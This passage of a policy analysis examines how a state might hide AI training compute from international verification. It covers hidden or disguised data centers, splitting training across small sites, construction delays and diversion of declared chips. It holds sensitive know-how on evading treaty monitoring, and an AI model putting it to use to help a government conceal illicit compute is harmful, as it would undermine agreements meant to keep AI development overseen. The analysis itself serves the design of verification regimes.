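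In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) classify methods that need little or no access to the suspected country as national technical means, a term for a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence work. They write that the value of whistleblower programs depends on how many accomplices a cheating state needs and how loyal they are. A larger site needs more builders, technicians and suppliers, so it is more likely to be exposed even if no satellite can see it.

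### Passing for another kind of site

A visible site can stay hidden if others mistake it for something else. Hiding it is harder when there are only a few similar sites, because inspectors can check them all.

Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, with 70% confidence, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite these figures, add that the count above 10 MW is probably too low because it misses some company-owned and Chinese sites. The industry has also grown a lot since then. Some cryptocurrency mines look similar to data centers. The US government has identified 137 mines, the largest drawing up to 500 MW.

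Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can distinguish an AI data center from an ordinary one. More than 80% of the electricity that data centers used in 2024 went to work other than AI, so a state could plausibly claim that an AI site was an ordinary data center. But OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so even several thousand large data centers would be few enough to inspect.

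Parshall makes a similar calculation for clusters inside factories, assuming that a factory's electricity use could mask a cluster only if the factory drew at least five times as much power as the cluster. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would draw 32 MW by Parshall's estimate, so it would need a host that used about 160 MW. The United States has only about fifty industrial sites of roughly that size, including refineries, steel mills, metal smelters and chip factories, so inspectors could visit all of them.

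A cluster of 2,048 H100s would draw 3.3 MW. If a host site must use five times as much electricity as the cluster it hides, fewer than 1,000 American sites could hide this one. Inspectors who visited these sites at random would need to make 329 visits a year to have a 95% chance of finding a single cluster within two years, assuming they always noticed it when they visited its site. A 100 MW cluster would need a host that used 500 MW, about as much as a large aluminum smelter. Countries with more heavy industry than the United States would have more such hosts.

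These numbers apply best to a government looking for cheating by private actors. Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust the readings from the grid, and leaves out sites that make their own power. A state that ran the covert program itself could falsify the readings. But foreign analysts can list a country's refineries and smelters without its help. The small number of large host sites therefore still limits where the state could hide a cluster of tens of megawatts, unless it put the cluster underground or passed it off as an ordinary data center.

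Teague and colleagues think that disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial building would be easier than burying it, and that either would be easier than putting it on the seabed. Equipment for an industrial building can arrive in ordinary shipments, and its staff attract no attention. An undersea site needs ships that can lay heavy power cables, and perhaps only 20 to 30 exist. Once running, an undersea cluster might escape notice entirely, because a microphone in the water would have to be within about 5 to 20 km to detect it, which usually means inside the state's territorial waters. But Teague and colleagues expect other governments would probably notice the construction or repairs. They do not estimate how large a disguised or underground site could be.

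### How far the published estimates disagree

| Source | Size of site | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 5,000 H100s, about 6 MW | A state could probably hide it |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | 10,000 H100-equivalents, 10–14 MW | Mostly detectable in the open, but nobody can rule out a hidden one |
| Parshall | 20,000 H100s, 32 MW | Only about fifty US industrial sites could mask its power use |
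| Scher and Thiergart | 100,000 H100s, about 130 MW | Likely detectable |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | 100,000 H100-equivalents, 100–140 MW | Difficult to hide, but nobody can rule it out |
| Teague and colleagues | 100,000 H100-equivalents, 150–200 MW | Possible to hide undersea, but others would probably notice the construction or repairs |
| Rahman | Frontier scale, now about 1,000 MW | Impossible to hide |

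These positions conflict less than their wording suggests and could both be right, because they concern sites of different sizes. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should track chips because inspectors cannot reliably find secret data centers, but they mainly have in mind clusters of about 5,000 chips. Rahman writes that frontier-scale sites "cannot be hidden", but he means sites at least a hundred times larger.

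Rahman makes the claim in one sentence of an introduction, citing Epoch AI and pointing to grid monitoring and satellite images. Neither method works well against an underground site that generates its own power. But a gigawatt site would also need cooling water and fuel on a scale that is hard to hide, so the claim is probably true for today's largest sites, though for more reasons than Rahman gives. None of these sources estimates a limit between 200 MW and a gigawatt.

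### A reasonable range for the ceiling

No published figure is a firm ceiling, because the evidence comes almost entirely from sites that nobody tried to hide. Public estimates of the largest site a state could hide may be too high, because intelligence agencies keep their abilities secret. They may also be too low, because the public wouldn't know about any very large site that a state had hidden successfully. The number of chips that nobody can trace, perhaps a million, sets only a very loose limit.

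A ceiling somewhere between 10 and 150 MW fits the evidence best. That is about 7,000 to 105,000 H100s.

The low end applies to a state that is closely watched and has few good locations. A 10 MW site is near the limit of what Clymer's classifier could find, even if it were unconcealed, and its daily fuel would fit in two trucks, so a competent government could probably hide one. The high end applies to a great power that prepared the site before the agreement, has a convincing cover story and can control everyone who works there. A site at the high end is close to the size that Scher and Thiergart call likely detectable and that Koopmanschap and Barten call difficult to hide.

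The safest single guess for the size of a hidden site is a few tens of megawatts. The state could not be sure what its rivals could see, so it would not know how large a site it could hide. It would have a reason to build well below its own best estimate, especially since it could not shrink a finished site if the risk turned out to be higher than expected. The 100 MW reference site is therefore a fairly optimistic case for the covert program.

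Even a 150 MW site would be small by current standards. With H100s, it would have about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

### More compute under the same ceiling

The computing power that fits under a fixed ceiling in megawatts rises as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips perform about 1.6 times as many operations per watt each year. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a working site had 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power in September 2026, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. Computing power per megawatt would rise by a factor of 2.7 in two years, or about 1.65 a year.

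The table below applies the 1.6-fold yearly rate for three years, starting from Nvidia's B300.

| Ceiling | With H100s | With B300s | With chips three years newer than the B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 7,000 | 12,000 | 47,000 |
| 50 MW | 35,000 | 58,000 | 240,000 |
| 100 MW | 70,000 | 116,000 | 470,000 |
| 150 MW | 105,000 | 173,000 | 710,000 |

All figures are in H100-equivalents. On this trend, a 10 MW site built three years from now would hold more computing power than a 50 MW site full of H100s. The 100 MW reference site would need two months instead of 14 to reach 10^27 operations. If an agreement relied on finding large sites, enforcing the same compute threshold would require finding smaller and smaller ones.

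Better chips mainly help the covert program break a fixed limit. They do not help it catch up with open developers, who can use the same chips and also build sites that draw more power. Better chips may also be harder to install discreetly because, as Parshall notes, the most efficient designs need specialized liquid cooling instead of ordinary air conditioning.

The trend might also slow under an agreement. Rahman assumes hardware under the MIRI draft would improve by only 6% a year. If performance per watt grew at that rate, the same site would hold just 19% more computing power after three years. The state would also have to obtain the new chips despite any tracking, and a program limited to an old stockpile would gain nothing from later improvements.

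## Splitting the cluster among many small sites

A state with more chips than it could hide at one site could divide them among several. Ten 10 MW sites would hold the same 70,000 H100s as the 100 MW reference site, and each would be near the size at which satellite images no longer reveal even an unconcealed data center. Splitting the cluster would help only if the chips could work together over long distances and ten small sites were harder to find than one large one.

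### Why training chips have to exchange data

A large training run uses many copies of the same model. Each copy processes a different share of a batch of text and calculates how its internal numbers, called parameters, should change. The chips then average these changes and update every copy before starting the next batch. Without this step, the copies would become separate models, each trained on only part of the data.

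Each update is about as large as the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, with about 235,000 updates. Over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second (Mbps), each update would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years. According to *Agora* (2026), chips in a data center can exchange hundreds of gigabits a second (Gbps), which is thousands of times as fast.

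Dedicated fiber can connect large sites well enough for ordinary training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW run across 23 American sites of 300 to 800 MW each, connected by 4,800 km of cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run. But each site is far above the single-site ceiling, and new cables between hidden sites could lead investigators from one to the next.

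### Synchronizing less often

The sites can also exchange data less often. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, often between 30 and 500. The sites then average the changes each copy has made since the last synchronization and use that average to update the shared model. Synchronizing every 100 steps instead of every step cuts traffic by a factor of 100. Sites can reduce traffic further by compressing their updates, and they can keep training while they send them.

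Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated the bandwidth needed to train a model with 405 billion parameters across multiple sites. To spend 95% of their time computing, sites would need 324 Gbps with ordinary training, 34 Gbps if they synchronized every 100 steps and 13 Gbps if they synchronized every 300. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used the approach on a real network to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions. The links ran at 2 to 5 Gbps, which existing connections between data centers can provide.

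Ordinary internet connections can support the training of a fairly large model. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model at about 20 sites, most with eight Nvidia B200 chips. The sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed by a factor of 146, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. Rahman estimates that the run used 4.8 x 10^23 operations, about half the MIRI draft's limit and a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4.

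Epoch AI finds that the largest decentralized training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. It considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible. It doubts that the small companies and volunteers behind these projects can gather enough chips this decade, but a state with a large stockpile would already have them.

### How much compute is lost

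Copies of a model that synchronize less often usually learn a little less from the same amount of computation, and the shortfall grows with the number of copies. Charles and colleagues measured prediction error on text the models had not seen. For a 2.4-billion-parameter model, the error was 0.3% higher with four copies than with ordinary training, and 1.1% higher with eight. The increase was larger for smaller models, at 3.9% for eight copies of a 35-million-parameter model. But the gap may not keep shrinking as models grow, since four copies of a 10-billion-parameter model still had 0.3% more error.

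Making up for these increases in error takes a larger percentage increase in compute, because error falls slowly as compute grows. On the trend that Charles and colleagues found for ordinary training, offsetting 1.1% more error would take about 25% more compute, and offsetting 0.3% would take about 6%. Epoch AI estimates a larger penalty, with eight sites needing 1.5 times as much compute, and extends this to 6 times as much for 10,000 sites.

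Other results vary widely. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that eight separate groups of chips matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion parameters. The average test scores in Google's summary were 64.1% and 64.4%, though such scores can miss small differences in prediction error. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports a much worse result for a small model trained across three supercomputers that synchronized only every 1,000 steps. Its prediction error was about 6% higher than with ordinary training.

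The Covenant model did about as well as Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B on several tests, despite training on about half as much text. But better data could explain this, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much splitting a cluster hurts training. *ImportAI 449* (2026) compares the model to those from 2023 or 2024.

If the penalty grows at the rate Epoch AI assumes, ten sites would lose about 36% of their compute and twenty would lose about 44%. Twenty 10 MW sites would then do slightly more useful training than the reference site. These estimates probably overstate the loss a state would face, since Google's results with eight groups were much better.

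### Reinforcement learning and finished models

The penalty applies mainly to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Most of the work is generating attempts, which each site can do by itself. A site only has to receive a new version of the model occasionally and send back its attempts, which are usually text.

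The sites do not have to wait for the latest version of the model either. According to Epoch AI, developers often use attempts from a version two to five updates old. When the company Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way, the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model.

Finished models are even easier to spread out, because each site can run its own copy and needs to exchange only questions and answers with users. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to police declared sites, where inspectors would limit the connections of each group of chips so that text could pass but training updates could not. Inspectors could not impose these limits on a hidden site.

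A covert program therefore loses less from splitting if it does less pre-training. If ten sites spent half their compute on reinforcement learning, and that half lost nothing to splitting, the overall loss would fall from 36% to 18%.

### The cost of duplicate sites

Small sites are easier to supply. A 10 MW site needs a tenth of the reference site's cooling water, so many more rivers would be suitable. But ten sites need ten access tunnels, ten power plants and ten sets of spare parts.

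At the earlier prices, digging out ten 10 MW sites would cost $140 million to $410 million, compared with $60 million to $180 million for the reference site. Electricity from small gas plants would add about $120 million a year. Over three years, the extra digging and electricity costs would total roughly $450 million to $600 million, or 15% to 20% of the price of an open 100 MW site.

Each site also needs its own technicians and guards. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes about five people, so ten sites with four posts each would need 200 people. Their wages would be small next to the cost of the chips, but each additional person could reveal the secret. Rahman also expects the risk of exposure through staff to grow with the number of sites.

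### The chance of discovery

If each site has the same chance of discovery and the risks are independent, the chance that other governments find at least one is:

1 − (1 − chance for each site)^(number of sites)

If each of 20 sites has an independent 5% chance of being detected, the chance that at least one is detected is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The table combines this formula with Epoch AI's estimate of the training penalty. The second column gives the size of the single-site run that would produce an equally good model.

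| 10 MW sites | Equivalent operations in 100 days | Chance of any discovery at 1% per site | At 5% per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 x 10^25 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 8.8 x 10^25 | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 1.5 x 10^26 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 2.7 x 10^26 | 18% | 64% |
| 100 | 9.8 x 10^26 | 63% | 99% |

If each site has a 5% chance of being discovered, a state willing to accept a 75% risk that at least one is found could have up to 27 sites, while a state that would accept only a 25% risk could have up to five. Twenty such sites are as risky as one large site with a 64% chance of discovery, so splitting the cluster is worthwhile only if small sites are much harder to find than a large one.

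However, the risks are unlikely to be independent. If each of the 20 sites has a 5% chance of discovery, the chance of at least one discovery could be anywhere from 5% to 100%, depending on how the risks are related.

Weaknesses shared across sites lower the chance that rivals find at least one, if the average risk per site stays the same. Suppose there is an even chance that rivals have a method that finds each site 10% of the time, and that otherwise they find nothing. The average risk per site is still 5%, but the chance that they find any site falls to 44%. If rivals would always find either every site or none, that chance is only 5%.

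A systematic search raises the chance that inspectors find at least one site. Suppose they check 5% of all suspicious buildings each year without repeating any, and the hidden sites are spread evenly through their list. Each site still has a 5% chance of discovery that year, but the inspectors are certain to find at least one.

Shared weaknesses seem more likely, because one government would design, supply and staff all the sites. For a given risk per site, shared weaknesses make it less likely that any site is discovered but more likely that the whole network is lost. A central team that knew about every site could also leak. If that team had a 10% chance of exposing the program, the overall chance of discovery would rise from 64% to 68%.

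Training can continue even if the state loses one site. When Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated very frequent hardware failures, a system of eight groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. But the discovery of even one site would prove that the state had broken the agreement.

### MIRI's analysis of very small sites

Rahman, who works at MIRI, studied a much more extreme split. Each site has a 100 Mbps internet connection and at most 16 H100-equivalents, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. The operation can last about two years. Rahman's simulator extrapolates from published experiments to find the cheapest arrangement for each size of run.

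| Size of run (operations) | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent run with an ideal model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 x 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 x 10^24 |
| 3.8 x 10^25 | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 x 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 x 10^25 |

The last column is lower for large runs because small sites have little memory and have to train a fairly small model on far more text than is efficient. Rahman considers this adjustment too large in mild cases, since developers often choose smaller models anyway because they are cheaper to run.

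Splitting the cluster this way makes it cheap to break the MIRI draft's limit, but not to approach the frontier. The 4,706 sites would hold about 75,000 H100s and take two years to perform 10^26 operations. The reference site, with slightly fewer H100s, could do the same in six weeks. Faster connections, at 1 Gbps, would cut the hardware cost of the 10^25 run from $31 million to $13 million. The figures for the largest runs are very uncertain because the simulator relies on experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model.

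MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an early summary of this work, proposes closing the loophole with a memory limit. Any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would have to be registered and monitored. MIRI expects this to force a covert program to use five times as many sites and nearly double its costs. Rahman's later paper estimates a cost increase of roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 operations.

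MIRI concludes that such an operation would be very unlikely to stay secret, given chip tracking, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. But MIRI assumes tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians. Its argument is strong for a run near the frontier and much weaker for a run that merely exceeds the limit, which would need two sites for 10^24 operations or 34 for 10^25. Rahman also rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programs against states as low, and that of chip registries and inspections as medium.

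Physical detection is even less effective against small sites. A site with 16 H100s would draw only about 22 kW, so it would need no large cooling system or power plant that a satellite could see. Baker and colleagues say verifiers must rule out "large, decentralized collections of AI chips" as well as hidden data centers. Scher and Thiergart cite distributed training as one reason to track chips instead of searching for secret sites. But splitting a cluster makes it less efficient, so the program needs more chips in total to compensate.

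## Construction delay and the pace of AI progress

A hidden program also loses time, whether it builds one site or twenty. The schedule penalty is the extra time before a hidden site starts running, compared with the same site built openly. It matters most when other developers are expanding, because they pull further ahead while the state is still building. If the open frontier grows by a factor g each year, a delay of d years leaves the hidden program behind by:

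gap = g^d

If the frontier grows 2.5-fold a year, a two-year delay costs a factor of about 6 and a three-year delay nearly 16.

The accounting formula treats delay as months lost from the operating time, which is the right way to count total operations over a fixed period, whereas the growth formula compares the hidden site with its rivals on the day it opens. Multiplying the two would count the same delay twice.

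### How fast the frontier is growing

The right growth rate depends on what the state wants to keep up with. Epoch AI publishes estimates for several quantities.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Gap after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | 2.5 | 6 | 16 |
| Total computing power of AI chips in existence | 2.6x | 2.6 | 7 | 18 |
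| Computing power of the largest data center | 3.3x | 3.3 | 11 | 36 |
| Compute used in frontier training runs | 5x | 5 | 25 | 125 |

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that sales grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further, but this could be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

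The total stock of chips includes everything sold in earlier years, so after a surge in sales, the stock and sales can grow at different rates for years. The two rates would converge if sales grew at a constant rate for long enough. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the stock's growth at 2.6-fold in a year, while an older Epoch AI estimate, which covers the 2023 surge, gives 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

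The estimated growth rate for the largest data center is based on only ten data points, several of which are expansions of the same site. When Epoch AI varied the data to reflect possible errors, the estimates mostly fell between 2.3 and 5.1. Growth also comes in steps. Epoch expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. A hidden site delayed from early to mid-2027 would therefore be only slightly smaller relative to the largest open site, but a delay to 2028 would reduce its relative size by a factor of about 2.5.

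Training compute has grown faster than chip sales partly because runs have become longer. Epoch AI estimates that training time grows about 1.4-fold a year and will reach its economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Without longer runs, fivefold growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold. The leading developers have also expanded their compute faster than the world's total chip supply has grown. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects this to become harder as their share rises. The last row of the table is therefore the least likely to hold for three more years.

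### Newer chips recover part of the loss

A site that opens late can use newer chips if the state can still buy them. The number of operations chips can perform per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year, so opening two years later would give a site with a fixed power supply about 2.6 times as much computing power. If the frontier grew 2.5-fold a year, newer chips would reduce the gap caused by a two-year delay from a factor of about 6 to about 2.4.

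That may understate how far the hidden program would fall behind. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the computing power of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year while their power needs doubled every year, so their energy efficiency improved only 1.25-fold a year. At that rate of efficiency improvement, a two-year delay would produce a fourfold gap.

Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has also bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, so a fixed budget buys 2.2 times as much after two years. A state that had to stockpile chips before an agreement began would get neither benefit and would face the full gap.

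### How long open sites take

The fastest large project is still xAI's first Colossus cluster. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, others told the company the cluster would take 24 months. It took 122 days, and xAI then doubled its size in another 92. But CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* notes that xAI refitted a closed Electrolux factory rather than building from the ground up.

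Colossus 2 is a better guide to what a well-funded builder can do at a larger scale, though it too used an existing building. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, land clearing began in February 2025, and the first cluster, with 239 MW of IT power, was working that October. By June 2026, less than 16 months after clearing began, the site had 946 MW.

Other projects have been slower. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the Amazon site in New Carlisle had nearly 500 MW running within 18 months. The first phase of Stargate Abilene took 13 to 16 months, depending on the start and finish dates used. Epoch AI puts the typical time for a full gigawatt at about two years.

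Phillips-Robins and colleagues also measured the time from the start of a project to first operation at 20 American sites. Sites that generated their own power took an average of 13 months, and those that relied on the grid took 25. They raised these figures to 18 and 30 months for a typical future project, because the sample may favor fast builders and the queue for grid connections is getting longer. Their estimates for other countries, which cover both kinds of site together, range from 22 months in the United Arab Emirates to 42 in Germany.

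Secrecy adds less delay to a data center where open construction is already slow. In Germany, much of the wait comes from the congested grid, and a government could avoid that wait by giving a secret project its own power plant. The hidden site might then open no later than an ordinary declared one.

### A timetable for a hidden site

No government has published how long it took to build a secret AI data center, but we can estimate a range from how long each part of the job would take. The table below does this for an underground version of the 100 MW reference site, using the digging times estimated earlier, and compares the total with 18 months for an open site that generates its own power.

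| Stage | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra surveys and design | None | 3 months | 6 months |
| Digging | 8 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| Installing equipment | 5 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| Extra time for secrecy | None | 7 months | 21 months |
| Total | 13 months | 35 months | 63 months |
| Delay compared with an open site | None | 17 months | 45 months |
| Gap if the frontier grows 2.5-fold a year | None | 3.7 | 31 |

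Epoch AI assumes the shortest time for installing equipment, with an ordinary data center starting up 150 days after builders finish the roof. A hidden site could match that only if its generators, pumps and computers arrived while crews were still digging.

Secrecy is assumed to add 25% to construction time in the middle case and 50% in the slow one. Vetting workers takes time, and a builder who cannot explain the project to suppliers will find it harder to fix a late delivery. The true figure could be much higher. The underground reactors at Zheleznogorsk took eight years from approval to first start-up, although a reactor is harder to build than a data center.

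A site disguised as an ordinary building would avoid the digging but remain visible to satellites. If secrecy added 25% to 50% to an 18-month project, the site would open about five to nine months late, and the gap would be 1.4 to 2. The schedule penalty therefore comes largely from building underground.

### What a year's delay costs an open builder

The delay also costs money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100 MW site for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In their model, opening a year late costs $550 million, or 5.5% of the site's value, and opening three months late costs about $178 million.

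These losses are small next to the site's income, which starts at nearly $200 million a month, because in the model a late site still earns most of that money, only later. The model discounts future income by 6% a year, so postponing everything by a year would reduce the site's value by 5.7%, almost exactly the loss the researchers found. A delay also postpones the largest expense, the chips, which the owner buys near the end of construction.

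For a state in an AI race, a year's delay would reduce the hidden program's computing power relative to its rivals by 60% if the frontier grew 2.5-fold a year. That is about ten times the percentage that the commercial owner loses. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recognize that early compute helps a developer build better models and tools, but their estimate values computing time at rental prices, which do not include the advantage of being first. The commercial figure is a better guide for a state that only wants a certain amount of compute and does not mind when it arrives.

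### How the agreement changes the gap

An agreement that slows everyone else's AI development also slows the rate at which a late covert program falls behind. Suppose a state could hide a 100 MW site of Nvidia B300 chips, equivalent to 116,000 H100s. Today the site would be about one thirteenth the size of Colossus 2. The table compares it with the largest non-secret site if the hidden one started running two years from now. Where the agreement permits a slow rise, the table assumes 25% a year.

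| What other developers do | Largest open site in two years | Hidden site with today's chips | Hidden site with chips two years newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, growth of 2.5x a year | 9.4 million H100-equivalents | 1/81 | 1/32 |
| Slow permitted rise, 1.25x a year | 2.3 million | 1/20 | 1/8 |
| Freeze | 1.5 million | 1/13 | 1/5 |

If the agreement collapsed, or the leading developers never joined it, those developers would face no agreed limit and would advance faster than the hidden program could. A hidden site that cannot expand falls further behind every year after it opens, while a site that isn't hidden can add buildings, as Colossus 2 has done. In this case, the argument that delay makes hidden training uncompetitive is strong.

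The penalty also depends on how fast the state could have grown openly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that this Chinese site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and will have 141,000 in early 2028, growth of about 1.5-fold a year. If a state could only have grown at that rate, a two-year delay would reduce its compute by a factor of 2.4. It would fall behind American developers by much more, but most of that gap would come from its chip supply rather than from hiding.

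If a freeze stops everyone else from growing, g is 1 and the gap stays the same however late the hidden site opens. Delay then adds to the wait instead of multiplying the gap. The site would need about three years to match the largest run of late 2026, whether it opened in 2027 or 2030. Without a freeze, it would finish such a run long after its rivals had moved on to larger ones.

Under a freeze, a state can benefit from a slow covert project only if the site stays hidden. A state that spent three years building and three years training would need to keep the site secret for six years. If other governments had a 20% chance of finding it each year, it would have about a one in four chance of staying hidden that long. At 5% a year, the chance would be nearly three in four. Because the frontier no longer outgrows a slow project under a freeze, stopping one depends on inspectors, who have to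 keep looking for as long as the agreement lasts.

**A slow permitted rise.** One detailed proposal for such a rise is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios and forecasts about AI. Buteau's *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast* describes it as limiting how fast the world may deploy new compute and robots. If growth were held to 25% a year, a three-year delay would leave a hidden program with old chips behind by only a factor of 2.

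A slow rise could even let the hidden program narrow the gap, by about 22% a year if it could keep installing chips that improved 1.6-fold a year. But the program would need a steady supply of new chips from a closely monitored industry. If hardware improved by only 6% a year, as Rahman assumes under the MIRI draft, the program would fall further behind.

### Progress in methods

Better training methods make old hardware more useful. If other developers face no limits, this does little to improve a late program's position relative to its rivals, who use the same methods and usually have them first. Their lead may be short, though. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026.

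Better training methods matter much more when compute isn't growing. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability kept falling threefold a year, the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite. After two years, matching the largest run of late 2026 would take a ninth as many operations, about 5 x 10^26. The hidden site could perform that many in about four months, compared with three years for the original number. A site that opened two years late and used the new methods would therefore finish sooner than one that opened immediately and used the old ones.

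The trend would probably slow under a freeze, since developers find many improvements by running large experiments. The agreement would determine how much of the remaining progress reached a covert program. The MIRI draft would restrict research, while Plan A would make it public. Buteau explains publication as a way to weaken the incentive to race for a secret advantage, but it would also give a covert program every improvement without requiring it to do the research.

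### Starting before the agreement

A state can avoid much of the delay from building in secret by starting to dig before the agreement begins, since each month of early work shortens the delay by a month. In the middle case above, a state that started digging 17 months early could open its site as soon as if it had waited for the agreement to begin and then built openly.

The wait for an agreement could provide that time. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the technology to monitor declared data centers would take one to two years to get ready. Negotiations and ratification might take longer still, and all of this would happen in public.

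Starting early also requires only a small share of the total budget. Digging costs 2% to 6% of the price of the reference site, and generators cost another 8% to 10%. A state that was unsure whether it would ever cheat could pay for both and decide later whether to buy the chips, which make up most of the cost. If no agreement came, it could still use the protected site openly.

Building before the agreement was signed would carry some risks for the state. It would have to choose the size and location before it knew what the agreement would prohibit or how inspectors would search. Its rivals could also photograph the construction before the state had any legal duty to explain it, and they could re-examine archived satellite images later. Negotiators could reduce the advantage of building early by requiring states to declare large underground halls and private power plants that they began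 several years before signing. But such a rule would be hard to agree on because many countries would resist opening their military bunkers to inspection.

### Chips that age in place

Chips lose value whether or not they are in use. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that owners replace them every four years, and cite an industry range of three to six years. If efficiency keeps improving 1.6-fold a year, new chips in four years will perform about 6.6 times as many operations per watt as new chips today. A state that bought its chips before digging and took two years to finish the halls would leave them in storage for half of the four-year replacement period.

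Replacing the chips is physically easier than building the site. The reference site would hold fewer than 900 racks of more than 100 kW each, so swapping them would take far less traffic than hauling away 27,000 truckloads of rock. Newer racks might need different pipes and power equipment, which are harder to change in a cavern than in a warehouse. The main obstacle, though, would probably be getting the new chips past whatever system tracks them.

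If a freeze also slowed chip development, the age of a hidden site's chips would matter less. At Rahman's rate of 6% a year, new chips would be only 26% more efficient after four years, and the site could keep its old ones until they failed.

### Forecasts of automated AI research

Some forecasters expect the decisive period to end before a new hidden site could open. The AI Futures Project wrote in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. A hidden site begun in December 2026 would open in November 2029 in the middle case and in January 2028 in the fast case.

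If the forecast is right and nothing slows development, a new underground site is nearly useless for competing at the frontier. Automated researchers would probably speed up progress in methods, so the true gap would grow faster than the gap in computing power alone. A state that believed the forecast would have more reason to use chips and buildings it already had.

AI Futures Project's dates have moved a great deal within a year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median date for a related milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI. The next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), changed the dates only slightly. But even if the November forecast were off by two years, automated researchers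 would only then arrive at about the same time as the middle-case site.

The forecast's exception for a deliberate slowdown matters more here than its exact date, because the agreement a covert program would break is meant to be such a slowdown. If the agreement worked, the forecast would no longer apply, and the hidden site would have years to catch up. If the agreement came only after automated researchers existed, a state that kept a copy of such a system could run it at a hidden site and use the compute there for research without first training a frontier model.

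## Diverting declared chips and data centers instead of building hidden ones

A state that wants more compute than an agreement allows could also misuse chips and data centers that the other parties already know about. Nuclear inspectors have long had to watch for both kinds of cheating. They call it diversion when a state takes nuclear material from a declared facility for a forbidden purpose, and clandestine production when it makes the material at a plant it never reported. Diversion leaves a gap in the inspectors' accounts, but a secret plant may not, so someone has to find the plant itself. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran an undeclared enrichment program while inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared.

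Baker and colleagues adapted their framework for AI from one the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear inspections. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work is what the state claims, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that the state has no hidden data centers. A cheating state would probably exploit the weakest of these three checks, so that check roughly determines how well the whole system works.

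A state can divert AI compute by running forbidden work at a declared site, removing chips from one, or leaving chips it bought earlier out of its declaration. It can also stop hiding, leave the agreement and take over its declared sites, which is called breakout.

| Route | Penalties it avoids | Penalties that remain or appear |
|---|---|---|
| Secret work at a declared site | Digging, power, cooling and construction delay | Inspectors and checks on the site's work |
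| Removing chips from a declared site | Buying extra chips | Missing chips in the count, and the costs of a hidden site |
| Never declaring chips bought earlier | Inspectors and checks on the chips' work | Sales records, aging chips and the costs of a hidden site |
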